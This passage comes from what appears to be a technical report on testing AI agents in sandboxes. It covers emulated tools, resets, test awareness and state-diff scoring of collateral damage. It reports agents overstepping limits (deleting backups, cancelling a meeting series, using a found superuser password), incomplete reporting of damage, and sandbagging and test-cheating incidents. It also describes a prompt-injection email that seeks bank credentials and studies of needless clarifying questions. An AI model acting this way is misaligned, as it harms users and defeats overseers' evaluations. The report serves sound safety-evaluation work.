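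A flag may also go unconfirmed because the emulator gave a reply that the real tool could not give, the judge misread the trace, or the reviewers thought the consequence too minor. An evaluator would need to know which, since a better judge would not prevent impossible replies.

Li and colleagues also repeat a comparison in which emulation takes about 15 minutes and real sandboxes take about 8 hours. They do not specify whether these times cover building an environment, running one case or running the whole set. This matters because an evaluator builds an environment once and may then use it for thousands of runs. The comparison makes it plausible that emulation saves a lot of time, but it can't be used to estimate the time per run.

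### Prepared replies and simulated users

*How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents OASIS, a benchmark with 435 tasks and 53 general-purpose tools, including a web search and a terminal. The developers generated a set of tool outputs for each task in advance and corrected them by hand, so OASIS doesn't invent replies during the run. When the agent makes a call, the program loads the outputs for that task and picks one that matches the query. It also carries earlier outputs forward so that later steps can build on them.

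Prepared replies make runs easier to compare, because two agents that make the same call should receive the same answer. They also let researchers check whether a model acts on its stated judgements, without giving it real tools. When Ma and colleagues asked the models beforehand whether the harmful tasks could cause harm, the models put the probability above 99 per cent. But when the models had to choose and use imitation tools themselves, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused only about 39 per cent of those tasks and Qwen3-235B-Thinking about 27 per cent.

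OASIS is much less suited to finding unanticipated behaviour. Its developers wrote a plan for each task and labelled the harmful steps. The main measure of severity is the share of those steps that the agent carried out:

$$HPS(t) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e_k h_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} h_k}$$

Here $h_k$ is 1 if step $k$ of the plan for task $t$ is harmful, and $e_k$ is 1 if the agent executed it. Harmful actions outside the plan change neither sum. The prepared outputs have a similar limit, because a terminal accepts any command and nobody can write a suitable reply to every one.

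HAICOSYSTEM is more open-ended. GPT-4o plays both the user and the tools in 132 scenarios, with five user profiles each. Some users have malicious aims, which the agent has to infer from the conversation. The user cannot see the tools' replies, so an agent may mislead the user about what it has done. Zhou and colleagues report safety risks in 62 per cent of runs, but they chose scenarios and users that would put agents under pressure, so the figure does not show how often risks arise in ordinary use.

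Simulated users can also hide problems. Zhou and colleagues found that well-meaning ones sometimes gave the agent information that helped it avoid harm. Simulated users tend to volunteer more than real people do, so some agents probably look safer in these tests than they would in an office. Another concern is that GPT-4o also judges the runs, though the researchers saw the same overall trends when they repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash as user and judge.

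### Errors of emulation

An emulator can give replies that would be impossible on the real system. It might report that the disk-cleaning agent has freed 310 gigabytes on a 250-gigabyte disk, or that it has deleted files in a folder it has no permission to change. The second error creates a false alarm, because the real server would have blocked the deletion. The emulator can also reject a call that would have worked, so that the agent never reaches the harmful step. An absurd reply may also reveal to a capable agent that it is in a test.

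An emulator that fails to keep track of state produces contradictory output. For example, an agent might delete `customers.dump`, list the folder later and see the file still there. It may then delete the file again or conclude that no harm was done. Either way, its later behaviour is based on output that no real server would give. Long runs are likely to be affected most, because the emulator has more earlier text to stay consistent with.

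Zhou and colleagues checked 100 of their runs and found that 94 per cent had no critical error in the simulated tools. That is accurate enough to compare models that behave badly in half of their runs, but the remaining errors are a serious problem for studying rare behaviour. If an agent does something alarming in 1 run out of 100 and the simulated tools make critical errors in 6, an evaluator has to rule out a tool error before blaming the agent.

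The hardest error to notice is a consequence that the emulator omits. To show the backup lost to `tidy.py`, a model would have to generate a whole file system and determine which files the program selects. Delayed effects, such as a nightly job that fails because its folder is gone, are even less likely to appear. In the PocketOS case, an emulator would have had to generate the shared storage volume that the founder described before it could show the damage. The evaluator can write such a hazard into the scenario, but only by anticipating it.

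### Rare and dangerous situations

Emulation lets evaluators test situations that are too dangerous, rare or expensive to build. Zhou and colleagues give the example of traffic control systems, for which no suitable programming interface exists. They can also test whether an agent will prescribe a controlled drug without checking the patient's details, with no patient involved. An evaluator can find out what an agent does when a payment service fails halfway through a transfer by adding a sentence to the emulator's instructions. Reproducing this failure in real software might take days.

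A test that simulates the tools may not need to simulate the consequences of the agent's actions accurately. If the agent asks to delete a patient's record without authority, the request is evidence about the agent, whatever the emulator returns next. The evaluator should check that the real tool could have given the earlier replies, since an impossible reply may have prompted the request. If it could have, the finding is useful even though no record ever existed. A run without a bad request is much weaker evidence, because the emulator may never have produced circumstances that would have led to one. Zhou and colleagues caution against concluding that simulation can fully replace real users and tools.

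## Building an environment the agent can change

A test that replaces the emulator with a working system still needs circumstances in which an agent can go wrong. A new container holds little except an operating system, so an agent inside it has almost nothing to damage. Testers have to add the software, records and accounts, and be able to restore them all after each run.

### The construction steps

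The evaluator first chooses the software. For the disk-cleaning agent, this means the same version of Linux as the company's servers, with the database, the logging service and the nightly backup job running. Services that run elsewhere, such as the mail server or the cloud provider, need local copies or imitations. *AcademiClaw* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that students set for agents, builds each container in two layers, a general base and a small task-specific addition, so most of the work can be reused across tasks.

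The harness is part of this choice. *LITMUS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the same 117 harmful requests under two open-source harnesses, OpenClaw and Hermes. GPT-5.3-Codex carried out 58.1 per cent of the requests in OpenClaw and 34.5 per cent in Hermes, while Qwen3.6-plus carried out 55.8 per cent in OpenClaw and 76.1 per cent in Hermes. A rate measured in one harness may therefore be badly wrong for an agent deployed in another.

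The environment's data must also be consistent. If an email mentions order 4471, that order should be in the database, under a customer who also has an invoice in the files. Otherwise the agent's search ends in an error, and a capable agent may conclude that the company is fake. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) generate linked data from a graph in *The World Won't Stay Still*. The graph's nodes are fields, such as a user ID or order ID, and its edges are the relations between fields and the tools that lead from one to another. For each task, their program picks a connected part of the graph and creates the records that the task requires, with shared identifiers and cross-references. It produced 3,000 task environments for online shopping and 300 for airline booking. An evaluator looking for unanticipated behaviour would also have to add records that the task does not require.

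The agent then needs an account with wider permissions than the task requires. Before the first run, the evaluator should log in to that account and carry out both the task and the damage by hand. If the account cannot delete the backup, every agent will pass. Zhang and colleagues tried each of their cases on a live system and rewrote or dropped the ones that failed.

A snapshot fixes the state in which a test starts. A container image stores files but no running programs, and any storage the container shares with its host needs a separate copy. A snapshot of a virtual machine can also include its memory. Databases and mail servers on other machines need snapshots from the same moment, or the restored records will be inconsistent. Simulated services make this easier. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) describes ClawsBench, a benchmark whose imitations of Gmail, Slack and other office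 services can save and restore their state exactly.

When the agent finishes or runs out of time, the evaluator takes a second snapshot, copies it out of the sandbox along with the trace and logs, and only then restores the first, since restoring erases the evidence. Keeping only some of the files can also lose evidence. AcademiClaw compares the files before and after a run and passes on only those that the agent created or modified. That suits a benchmark that grades what an agent has produced, but in the disk-cleaning test it would discard the main finding, because a deleted file is neither new nor modified.

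Setting up the environment can take longer than running the test. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) reports about eight person-hours and $50 in API costs to prepare an agent for a single evaluation, in which it had to submit an iOS app. The work covered the virtual machine, the logging, and accounts for email, GitHub and Apple's developer programme. The team also did two dry runs to find faults in the set-up. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) automates much of the construction by generating a task, its tools and its scoring from a written description. This makes varied environments easier to produce, although they will probably contain few hazards that the description did not suggest.

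### Room to go wrong

The case for surplus permissions starts from collateral damage, the agent's changes $W(\tau)$ minus the permitted ones, $A$. Let $R$ be all the changes that the agent's account could make in this environment. The agent cannot make a change outside $R$, so

$$CD(\tau) = W(\tau) \setminus A \subseteq R \setminus A$$

If the evaluator limits the account's permissions to exactly what the task needs, then $R = A$ and the right-hand side is empty. The evaluator will then see no collateral damage from any agent, even a reckless one. This happens in the disk-cleaning test if the account can delete files only under `/var/log` and `/tmp`.

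Unrelated records matter for the same reason, since deleting a backup belongs to $R$ only if there is a backup. But the size of $R \setminus A$ is a poor guide to whether anything will happen. Ten thousand files in a folder the agent never opens hardly change the test. The extra records should be where the agent will work, such as on the disk it is cleaning or in the table next to the one it has to correct. The backup in the disk example is a good hazard because it is large and old, like the files the agent ought to delete.

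An evaluator who plants one backup and writes a check for its loss is testing for anticipated behaviour. A more varied environment might include a colleague's drafts, a half-finished database migration and an old script with a password in it, so that the agent can do things nobody has written a check for. A few of these items can serve as canaries, but most should be ordinary.

The permissions the agent will have in deployment usually exceed what any single task needs. Testing it with even broader permissions can show what a company would risk by being careless with access. The evaluator should report those results separately, because the deployed agent could not do the same things.

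### Leftovers from earlier runs

Suppose an agent would delete the backup every time it did the disk-cleaning task, and the evaluator runs the task ten times on one server without restoring it. The agent deletes the backup in the first run and passes the other nine because there is no backup left to delete. The evaluator records one failure, but would have recorded ten after restoring the server before each run. The later runs also start with the disk 61 per cent full, so they aren't really tests of the same task.

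Leftovers from an earlier run can also make an agent look worse. If `tidy.py` is still in the home folder, the next agent may run a script it didn't write. If an agent schedules a deletion for the following night, the files may disappear during another agent's run. The evaluator has to reset not only files but also the harness's long-term memory, sent emails, changed passwords and queued jobs.

A simple check is to take a new snapshot after each restoration and compare it with the original. Some differences, such as timestamps, are harmless. Any other difference suggests that the reset missed something, and the evaluator should find out what before the next run.

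### Three working designs

*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni et al., 2025) puts an agent in a container with office software and simulated colleagues. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) creates a separate set of emails, web pages and accounts for each task. LITMUS tests agents on an Ubuntu system and tries to undo the effects of each dialogue.

| | OpenAgentSafety | AgentCanary | LITMUS |
|---|---|---|---|
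| Tasks | 356, from 80 written by hand | 496 | 819, from 117 basic requests |
| Working software | Shell, files, Python, browser and three web applications | Linux shell and files, with local web, mail and name servers | Ubuntu 24.04 |
| Simulated | Colleagues and customers | Banking, social media and other business services | The user |
| Reset | A separate container image for each task | A temporary container for each task | Commands written for each case |

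The web applications in OpenAgentSafety are local copies of OwnCloud (file sharing), GitLab (code) and Plane (issue tracking), so if an agent publishes a confidential file there, the file stays inside the sandbox. The agent can also message colleagues and customers, who are played by a language model and may have aims that conflict with the user's. In one task, a dismissed employee asked the agent to make a private code repository public, and several models agreed.

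Many runs never reached the risky part. Depending on the model, 35 to 49 per cent of the tasks ended earlier, typically because the agent could not log in, got lost on a website or misused a tool. Vijayvargiya and colleagues leave these runs out of their unsafe rates, which ranged from 49 to 73 per cent for seven models from 2024 and 2025. (The range of 50 to 86 per cent that the survey of benchmarks quotes covers only the tasks with a well-meaning user.) For Claude Sonnet 4, the unsafe share of all tasks was

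$$(1 - 0.397) \times 0.491 \approx 0.30$$

A newer model that logs in without trouble would face the risk more often, so it could do more damage in total even if it behaved no worse each time. Early failures may be less common than reported, however. Human reviewers classed 20.7 per cent of a sample of GPT-4o's runs as early failures, compared with 42.4 per cent for the automated judge.

OpenAgentSafety also shows that a deep environment can let an agent change far more than the test scripts examine. Each task's script checks the final state for specific unsafe outcomes, such as the deletion of a protected file. A second model judges the trace and may notice other things.

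**AgentCanary** starts from a specification of everything that must exist before the agent receives its request. In one task, the user asks for a summary of an email about a holiday. The email hides an instruction to read bank credentials from the file `key.txt` and send the account's statements to an outside address. A program places the email in the inbox and the credentials in the workspace, and creates a virtual bank account that the credentials open. Without the account, an agent that obeyed the hidden instruction would get an error, and the test could record only an attempt to send the statements.

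Most of the 496 tasks contain an attack, but the 55 without one are more useful for studying what an agent does without being asked. They pair an ordinary request with an environment where the convenient shortcut does harm, for instance because the request is ambiguous or the action is hard to undo.

Each task runs in its own temporary container, so nothing carries over to the next. Tasks with several sessions keep their state between sessions, so a false rule in the agent's memory can take effect long after it was stored. AgentCanary's business services follow the formats and basic behaviour of real ones, but probably lack the less common behaviour of real services. For example, a real bank might freeze a suspicious transfer, but a simulated one will do so only if it has been programmed to.

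In **LITMUS**, GPT-4o plays the user and answers yes if the agent asks whether the user is sure. The agents carried out between 40.6 and 71.5 per cent of the basic requests in OpenClaw. All of these requests are harmful, so the figures do not measure what an agent does during ordinary work.

The snapshots in LITMUS record only the output of a few inspection commands, such as one that reports whether the firewall is active. A language model derives these commands from the written criteria for each case, and another model restores the system by running commands written for that case. If an agent turned off the firewall and deleted a log, the snapshot might show only the firewall change, and the restoration might leave the log missing.

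Restoration sometimes fails even for the changes it covers. Human reviewers checked 351 cases and found failed restoration commands in ten (2.85 per cent), or three or four for every pass through the 117 requests. These failures occurred even though the system rewrites and retries commands that fail. Zhang and colleagues' claim that their design guarantees full isolation between cases is too strong. Restoring a complete disk image is the better method for unanticipated behaviour, because no one can write an undo command for a change they didn't expect.

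### What an agent can learn about its sandbox

An agent might also work out that it is in a test from any program or record in its environment. In *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how much OpenClaw could learn in this way. The researchers blocked outside network access, leaving only the internal connections to language models, and prompted the agent to discover how and why they had deployed it.

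The agent identified the institute, the cloud provider and the hardware. It inferred part of the internal architecture and the full name of the employee operating the agent. It also reconstructed an accurate chronology of the institute's research themes from the names of more than a thousand fine-tuned models. It concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation.

AISI tightened the sandbox after each round of prompting. For example, it added an intermediate layer that showed the agent only dummy access keys and addresses, to hide whose system it was. The agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information. It therefore seems wiser to build the environment without real staff names, internal domain names or lists of other projects than to try to hide them later.

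Removing every detail may not work either because, as AISI points out, an empty environment can itself signal a test. A better replacement is probably an invented company whose details fit together, so the evaluator again needs linked data.

AISI had told the agent to investigate, so the experiment does not show how often an agent would investigate unprompted during an ordinary task such as cleaning a disk. Even without investigating, an agent may realise it is in a test if the server's name contains "test" or every file dates from the same afternoon.

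### Whether recognition changes behaviour

AISI's concern is that an agent aware of the evaluation may behave differently than in deployment, for example by deliberately performing badly in order to seem less capable (sandbagging). Let $a$ be the share of runs in which the agent recognises the test, $u_1$ the rate of unsafe behaviour in those runs, and $u_0$ the rate in the others. The evaluator measures

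$$U = a\,u_1 + (1-a)\,u_0$$

If the agent rarely suspects a test when deployed, and nothing else differs, its rate in deployment is about $u_0$. The measurement is then off by $a(u_1 - u_0)$. An agent could recognise every test and still give an accurate result if $u_1$ and $u_0$ were equal.

There is a reasonable case that they often nearly are. Much of the damage that concerns an evaluator comes from carelessness, and an agent can know that a server is a sandbox without knowing which of its files is the only backup. To hide bad behaviour, the agent would also need some reason to look better than it is. But an agent that suspects a test may check more before it deletes anything, which would lower $u_1$ without any intent to deceive.

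Some indirect evidence comes from LITMUS, where some versions of the harmful requests claim that the agent is in a test or a debugging session. With the Hermes harness, two models carried out these percentages of the requests:

| Addition to the request | DeepSeek-v3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5 | 46.7 |
| User claims an authorized security exercise | 84.1 | 0.6 |
| User claims a debugging session | 79.5 | 1.7 |
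| Skill file claims a safety test | 83.5 | 64.7 |
| Skill file claims extra privileges, with no mention of a test | 82.1 | 64.1 |

When the user made the claim, DeepSeek-v3.2 became somewhat more willing and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused almost everything. Zhang and colleagues think Claude treated the claim as a sign of an attack, while DeepSeek took it as legitimate context. When a similar claim appeared in a skill file, Claude became more willing. But for both models, the skill file with only a claim of extra privileges had nearly the same effect, so mentioning a test may have contributed very little.

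These changes in behaviour are large, but telling a model that it is in a test differs from the model noticing by itself. The claims also included or implied authorization for the harmful action, which alone could change an agent's behaviour. The results still suggest that the direction of the effect depends on the model, so an evaluator can't assume that awareness makes agents look safer.

Recognising a test may even make an agent's behaviour worse. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) summarises OpenAI's preliminary account of an incident in July 2026, in which models under evaluation inferred that the company Hugging Face might host material related to their test and went looking for secret information they could use to cheat. The models almost certainly had some idea that they were being evaluated, since they tried to cheat.

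An agent's belief that it is in a test can also be wrong, or only partly right. The same paper describes Anthropic's review of cases in which models were given open-ended hacking exercises and told they were in an offline simulation. The environment actually had live internet access, and the models gained unauthorized access to systems at three organizations. An evaluator therefore shouldn't dismiss harmful conduct just because the agent thought nothing was real.

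It can be hard to tell afterwards what an agent believed. In a separate post about a small number of events in one of its evaluations, AISI says it cannot tell for sure at what point the agent realised that its actions were affecting the real world, or how far it took the situation to be invented. AISI's analysis so far gives "a mixed picture".

### Checking for an effect

An evaluator can estimate $u_1$ and $u_0$ by having the agent perform the same tasks in two versions of the environment, one more realistic than the other. The versions should differ only in details that hint at a test, such as the server's name (`sandbox-03` in one, `fileserver-ams` in the other). Permissions and records must stay the same, which they did not in *ANCHOR*.

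Suppose that the agent's messages mention a test in 60 per cent of the runs in the obvious version and 20 per cent in the believable one, and that the unsafe rates are 8 and 10 per cent. If the hints affect conduct only through recognition, then

$$u_1 - u_0 = \frac{8 - 10}{0.6 - 0.2} = -5 \text{ percentage points}$$

So $u_1$ is 6 per cent and $u_0$ is 11 per cent, which means the believable version came closer to the deployment rate but still underestimated it. The estimate is fragile because, with rates like these, it takes about 1,600 runs of each version for a gap of two points to reach twice its standard error. An agent may also recognise a test without mentioning it. If so, the difference in recognition is probably larger than the one measured from the messages, and the formula exaggerates the effect.

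Two versions may also differ in some unintended way, so it is better to have many. Li, Xie and colleagues generated 200 versions of their shopping environment, each by making an explicit change to the one before. They varied the tools and the data, and an evaluator could vary the hints in a similar way.

The other check compares the sandbox with records of real use. The evaluator picks an action that both record in the same way, such as deleting a file outside the folder the user named, and rebuilds a sample of real tasks in the sandbox. The model, permissions and harness should match deployment. In LITMUS, switching the harness between OpenClaw and Hermes changed the models' results by 12.4 percentage points on average, enough to hide a modest effect of a model recognising the test.

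If the agent makes such deletions in 2 of 1,000 sandbox runs and in 9 of 1,000 real tasks, something about the sandbox may be suppressing them. For example, the agent may recognise that it is being tested, or the simulated user may be unusually patient. Equal rates would be reassuring only about actions that the deployment records capture. A company often has no copy of a server from just before the agent changed it, so its records may miss damage that the sandbox would have shown.

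## Judging a run by the changes it leaves behind

An evaluator with a sandbox has a full copy of the system from just before the agent started, which a company's records of real use usually lack. The evaluator can compare that copy with one from the end of the run, list every difference, and check each one against what the task allowed. A deleted file appears on that list whatever command the agent used to delete it.

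Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, uses two terms from program specification for the two parts of this judgement. The postcondition describes what the agent had to bring about, such as free space on the disk. The frame condition requires everything else to stay as it was. A check that covers only the postcondition can miss nearly all damaging runs. On one task in *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), 18 of 20 damaging runs passed the environment's own success check because the agents had altered fields the check did not cover.

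### From two snapshots to a list of findings

After the run, a program compares the two snapshots. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, do this for local copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar, whose contents they store in database tables. If $T_{\text{before}}$ and $T_{\text{after}}$ are the records at the start and the end, the state diff has three parts:

$$\Delta_{\text{add}} = T_{\text{after}} \setminus T_{\text{before}} \qquad \Delta_{\text{del}} = T_{\text{before}} \setminus T_{\text{after}}$$

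$$\Delta_{\text{mod}} = \{(x, x') : x.\text{pk} = x'.\text{pk} \,\wedge\, x \neq x'\}$$

Here $\text{pk}$ is the primary key, an identifier that a record keeps when its contents change. The first two parts have to match records by this key, or an edited record would also show up as one deletion and one addition. For files, the path can be the key, and a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the contents) shows whether the file has changed. A renamed file looks like a loss until the program finds a new file with the same hash.

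The raw list is usually long, because a running server changes by itself. A simple way to find these routine changes is to leave the environment running for the length of a task with no agent in it and compare the snapshots. This won't reveal the routine changes that the work itself causes, such as compiled files, so the evaluator should also do the task correctly by hand and see what else changes. *SWE-Misbehavior* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, filters cache files out of its lists of created and updated files. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which studies when to approve a coding agent's actions, ignores build products that a command can regenerate. Ignoring files that can be regenerated is a good rule in general, since losing one does very little harm.

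Filters should be narrow. If the evaluator excludes all of `/var/log` from the diff, an agent can erase the record of its own commands without the change showing up. It is safer to ignore new lines at the end of a log and flag any change to the earlier ones. Agent-Diff ignores individual fields, such as the time of a record's last update, and compares the rest of the record.

The program then compares the remaining changes with the authorization set. In Agent-Diff, each permitted change names a table, a type of change, the expected values and the expected number of records. Every change in the diff must match one of these entries or affect only ignored fields, which Pysklo and colleagues call a closed-world rule. A single change that does neither reduces the task's score to zero.

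Alternatively, the evaluator can prepare the correct final state and compare the result with it. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) does this for 507 business cases, such as retail returns and insurance claims, and catches duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects. This works well when there is one right outcome. But an agent can free up disk space in thousands of acceptable ways, so for that task the evaluator needs a rule, such as allowing the agent to delete files only under `/var/log` and `/tmp`.

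The last step is to grade severity. In the disk-cleaning example, two changes fall outside the rule: the lost backup and `tidy.py` itself, a new file the user never asked for. A plain count treats them as equally severe. The evaluator should ask about each change whether anyone can undo it, whether anyone outside the company could see it, and what depended on the thing that changed. Attempting the recovery is a better way to answer the first question than guessing.

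### Cancelling one meeting and losing the series

SABench, the benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, records the tool, action, target and changed fields for each write the agent makes, and whether anyone outside the workspace could see the effect. These records are used to subtract the authorized and bookkeeping writes from everything the agent did.

In its main illustration, a user asks an agent to cancel one occurrence of a recurring meeting, and the agent also cancels the series. Suppose the meeting is a project review with occurrences on 14, 21 and 28 April and 5 May, and the user wants to cancel the one on 21 April. The sets are then

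$$W = \{\text{cancel occurrence (21 April)},\ \text{cancel series (project review)}\}$$

$$A = \{\text{cancel occurrence (21 April)}\}$$

$$W \setminus A = \{\text{cancel series (project review)}\}$$

The run meets the goal condition, since the meeting on 21 April is no longer scheduled. A check of the goal alone passes the run, and would even pass an agent that had cancelled only the series. The authorization check reports collateral damage, and also marks it as external if any invitees were clients.

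A state diff of the same calendar would list four cancelled meetings, three of them unauthorized. SABench counts one unauthorized write where the diff counts three unauthorized changes, so their totals are not comparable. The share of runs with at least one finding is safer to compare.

The bookkeeping allowance would not help this agent, because it covers only marking an email as read, and only if the agent also does something else with that email, such as answering it. Calendar and ticket changes always need explicit permission. In another task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint about a slow service, and an internal ticket about the same complaint is open. Four of the 11 models sent the reply and then added a comment to the ticket that many employers would welcome but nobody had asked for.

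Instead of inspecting a whole system, SABench's oracle extracts the successful writes from the logged tool calls, replays them in order on the starting state and checks the result. This works because only 18 of the agents' actions change anything, and the benchmark's developers know the effect of each. If the log contains only `python3 tidy.py`, the oracle has no writes to replay, so a test that gives the agent a shell needs real snapshots. One advantage of replay over comparing snapshots is that a write stays on the list even if the agent later reverses it.

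### What the SABench figures measure

The developers wrote 47 templates and made four or five tasks from each, 201 in all. They combined four arrangements of the data with four kinds of trap: an ambiguous request, a look-alike target, a change that spreads to other people, and an invitation to do more than the user asked. Each of the 11 models attempted each task once, with at most 16 steps.

The counts for all tasks and for the two groups separately are as follows, with some of them worked out from the published rates:

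| | All tasks | Unambiguous tasks | Ambiguous tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 2,211 | 1,716 | 495 |
| Reached the goal | 1,972 (89.2%) | 1,477 (86.1%) | 495 (no goal to fail) |
| Did collateral damage | 337 (15.2%) | 145 (8.4%) | 192 (38.8%) |
| Did both | 252 | 60 | 192 |
| Damage among runs that reached the goal | 12.8% | 4.1% | 38.8% |

Most of the runs behind the 12.8 per cent figure come from the ambiguous tasks. These have no goal conditions, so every run on them counts as having reached the goal, even if the agent guessed wrongly which email to forward. The 4.1 per cent figure (95 per cent interval 2.2 to 6.4) is therefore a better estimate of the share of successful runs that hide some damage.

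Failure and damage also often went together on the unambiguous tasks. Of the 239 runs that missed the goal, 85 (36 per cent) did collateral damage, compared with 4.1 per cent of those that reached it. One mistake can probably cause both, as when an agent moves the wrong meeting. The benchmark's developers call task success a poor proxy for safe tool use. On these tasks it is a partial proxy, since flagging every failed run would have caught 85 of the 145 damaging runs and missed the other 60.

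However, the models differ little in how often they succeed. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 reached the goal about equally often (87.6 and 88.1 per cent), but DeepSeek V3.2 did collateral damage in 23.9 per cent of runs, compared with 7.5 per cent for GPT-5.4. Damage was about twice as common when records were linked, as in a recurring series or an email with a related ticket.

An agent can avoid all collateral damage by asking a question every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest damage rate, at 5.5 per cent, but it also asked needless questions most often, in 17.3 per cent of unambiguous runs. In another experiment, the developers told three models to stop and ask before any external change or any change to a target the user had not named. Collateral damage fell by 52 to 71 per cent, but the models reached the goal 13 to 17 percentage points less often. An evaluator should therefore report needless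 questions alongside damage.

### Who decides what the user authorized

The boundary between permitted and unpermitted changes is a convention. To check SABench's boundary, its developers asked three people who had not worked on it to judge whether 106 writes were permitted, without seeing the oracle's verdicts. There was a clear majority judgement on 78 of the writes, and it matched the oracle's verdict on 72 of those (92.3 per cent). In the other six cases, the oracle had flagged a write that the majority would have allowed.

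The 92.3 per cent excludes the 28 writes, about a quarter of the sample, on which the three people reached no clear majority. Many of these writes may have no settled answer for an oracle to match. The people also disagreed with some of the benchmark's ambiguity labels. They saw a need for clarification in 10 of 13 tasks labelled ambiguous and in 8 of 48 labelled clear.

The developers then recalculated the damage rate under more permissive rules:

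| Rule | Runs with collateral damage |
|---|---|
| Standard rule | 15.2% |
| Also allow more bookkeeping, such as comments on a ticket the task already covers | 15.2% |
| Also allow any further change to an object the user authorized changing | 13.3% |
| Count only changes that outsiders can see | 7.6% |

Trivial extras don't explain the result, since the wider bookkeeping rule removes only 12 of 421 unauthorized writes. But counting only externally visible changes halves the rate, and leaves it at just 2.0 per cent on unambiguous tasks. The ranking of the models changes much less. Such a test is therefore more reliable for comparing two agents than for estimating how often one of them oversteps. For either use, the evaluator should write the authorization set before the run and publish it with the result.

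### Comparing real databases before and after

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* applies the method to nine real database systems. Its researchers built a fictional online shop with production data and a separate staging area for tests. Every fiftieth production record is under a legal hold and serves as a canary. After each run, a program compares the data, accounts and settings with their state before the run. The main outcome is whether canaries are missing or altered beyond what the task justified, and remain so after an attempt to recover them with the database's own tools.

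Six small open-weight models worked on ordinary requests with a hazard nearby, in 9,468 runs. The four main models gave these results on five of the systems, with default settings and about 432 runs on each:

| Database | Canaries lost at first | Still lost after recovery | Original records lost, not just the backup copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 14.4% | 0% | 0% |
| ClickHouse | 15.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
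| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 13.7% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 15.3% | 7.2% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 13.2% | 11.1% |

ClickHouse had the highest loss of the nine systems before the recovery attempt, but only Cassandra had less afterwards. Cassandra automatically takes a snapshot before anyone empties or drops a table, and ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for eight minutes. A severity grade based on the diff alone would not have reflected how much data could be recovered. The researchers added the recovery attempts for these two systems after seeing the first results. They made them within seconds of the mistake, so a company that noticed a dropped ClickHouse table the next morning would recover less.

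The last column shows that the damage rate depends heavily on the authorization set. In 215 of the 392 runs with permanent loss under default settings, the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table. Of these, 154 came from a task that told the agent which five tables the application used and asked it to remove anything else. The backup was not among the five, so the user had authorized its deletion if the request is read literally. The scoring still counted the deletion as damage, though an evaluator could defend either choice.

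The other 61 came from a request to reduce disk usage, which is close to this report's disk-cleaning example. That task led to permanent loss in 114 of 324 runs (35 per cent), most often of the backup copy or the audit log. The models had at most 12 billion parameters, apart from one that activates about 3 billion of its 35 billion at a time, and the researchers had planted the hazards. The figure is weak evidence of how often a commercial agent would cause such a loss, but it makes the invented example look realistic.

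Asking the agents what they had changed would have been a poor substitute for the comparison. In at least 149 of 739 damaging runs, the agent wrote no report that would have helped anyone find the damage. In most of these, it ran out of turns before writing a report.

### Testing the comparison with known damage

An empty list of findings can mean that the agent did no damage or that the comparison can't detect damage. The evaluator can tell which by making a harmful change on purpose and checking that the comparison reports it. The database researchers did this on every system before their experiment. *Shall We Approve?* uses tools with hidden harmful effects, and its developers checked that each project was intact before its tool ran and damaged afterwards. They also made a harmless version of each tool and confirmed that it achieved the goal without damage, which guards against false alarms.

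Software developers call this mutation testing. Abrich used it to test the checks in two existing benchmarks, AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, and WorkArena, which has agents fill in business forms. He edited correct runs by hand. When the edit left out work or entered a wrong value, the checks rejected 252 of 261 runs. The other nine were still correct because the form's default value was the right one.

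The tests missed some unrequested changes. One AppWorld task asks the agent to send payment requests to three coworkers who owe their share of a dinner. Abrich's edited run sent one of the requests twice, and the tests still passed the run. They matched each request to a coworker by name, so the duplicate matched the same coworker as the original, and no test counted the requests. The tests missed duplicates in six of 48 AppWorld tasks. Adding a test of the number of new records caught the duplicates in all six and still passed the six correct runs.

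WorkArena has a check for unrequested fields, but it stores the evidence in the web page, which is replaced when the form is submitted. When Abrich called the check once after submission, all 36 valid runs with an extra field passed. Checking after every step caught many such edits, but still missed text and reference fields filled in last. Abrich chose his edits after reading the benchmarks' code, so these counts are not error rates. He also cites a study by Sun, who altered correct final states in three benchmarks. The benchmarks' checks rejected 100 of 110 harmful alterations, and the ten they missed were all collateral changes.

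Injected damage only tests for the kinds of damage that somebody thought to inject. The database study passed its own test and still had a blind spot. One task asked the agent to fix a nightly report that failed because of a few faulty orders, and in 19 runs the agent deleted production orders that were not canaries. None of the planned damage measures counted these deletions, and the researchers noticed them only when they read the transcripts. With one canary in every 50 records, an agent that deletes five records at random misses all the canaries with probability

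$$\left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^5 \approx 0.90$$

The researchers could recount the losses afterwards, so their records seem to have contained evidence that the scoring didn't account for. An evaluator should therefore trace each injected change through to the verdict, and ask someone who didn't write the scoring rules to choose the changes.

False alarms need the same attention. In one run on a read-only task, the Valkey database lost all its data, although the agent had issued no statement that could have caused the loss. The researchers think their own harness had restarted the server. In a ClickHouse run, the agent renamed the orders table, and the scoring counted the table as lost even though all its rows were intact.

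### What a final diff cannot show

An agent that opens a confidential file usually leaves it unchanged. *SWE-Misbehavior* detects created, updated and deleted files by comparing file sets, but it needs a language model to check the execution logs for files read unnecessarily. In the database study, the main models saw a superuser password, which would have let them do almost anything, in 106 of 4,032 runs with restricted permissions. They used it in 24 of those runs. In the other 82, the state of the database didn't show that the agent had seen the password.

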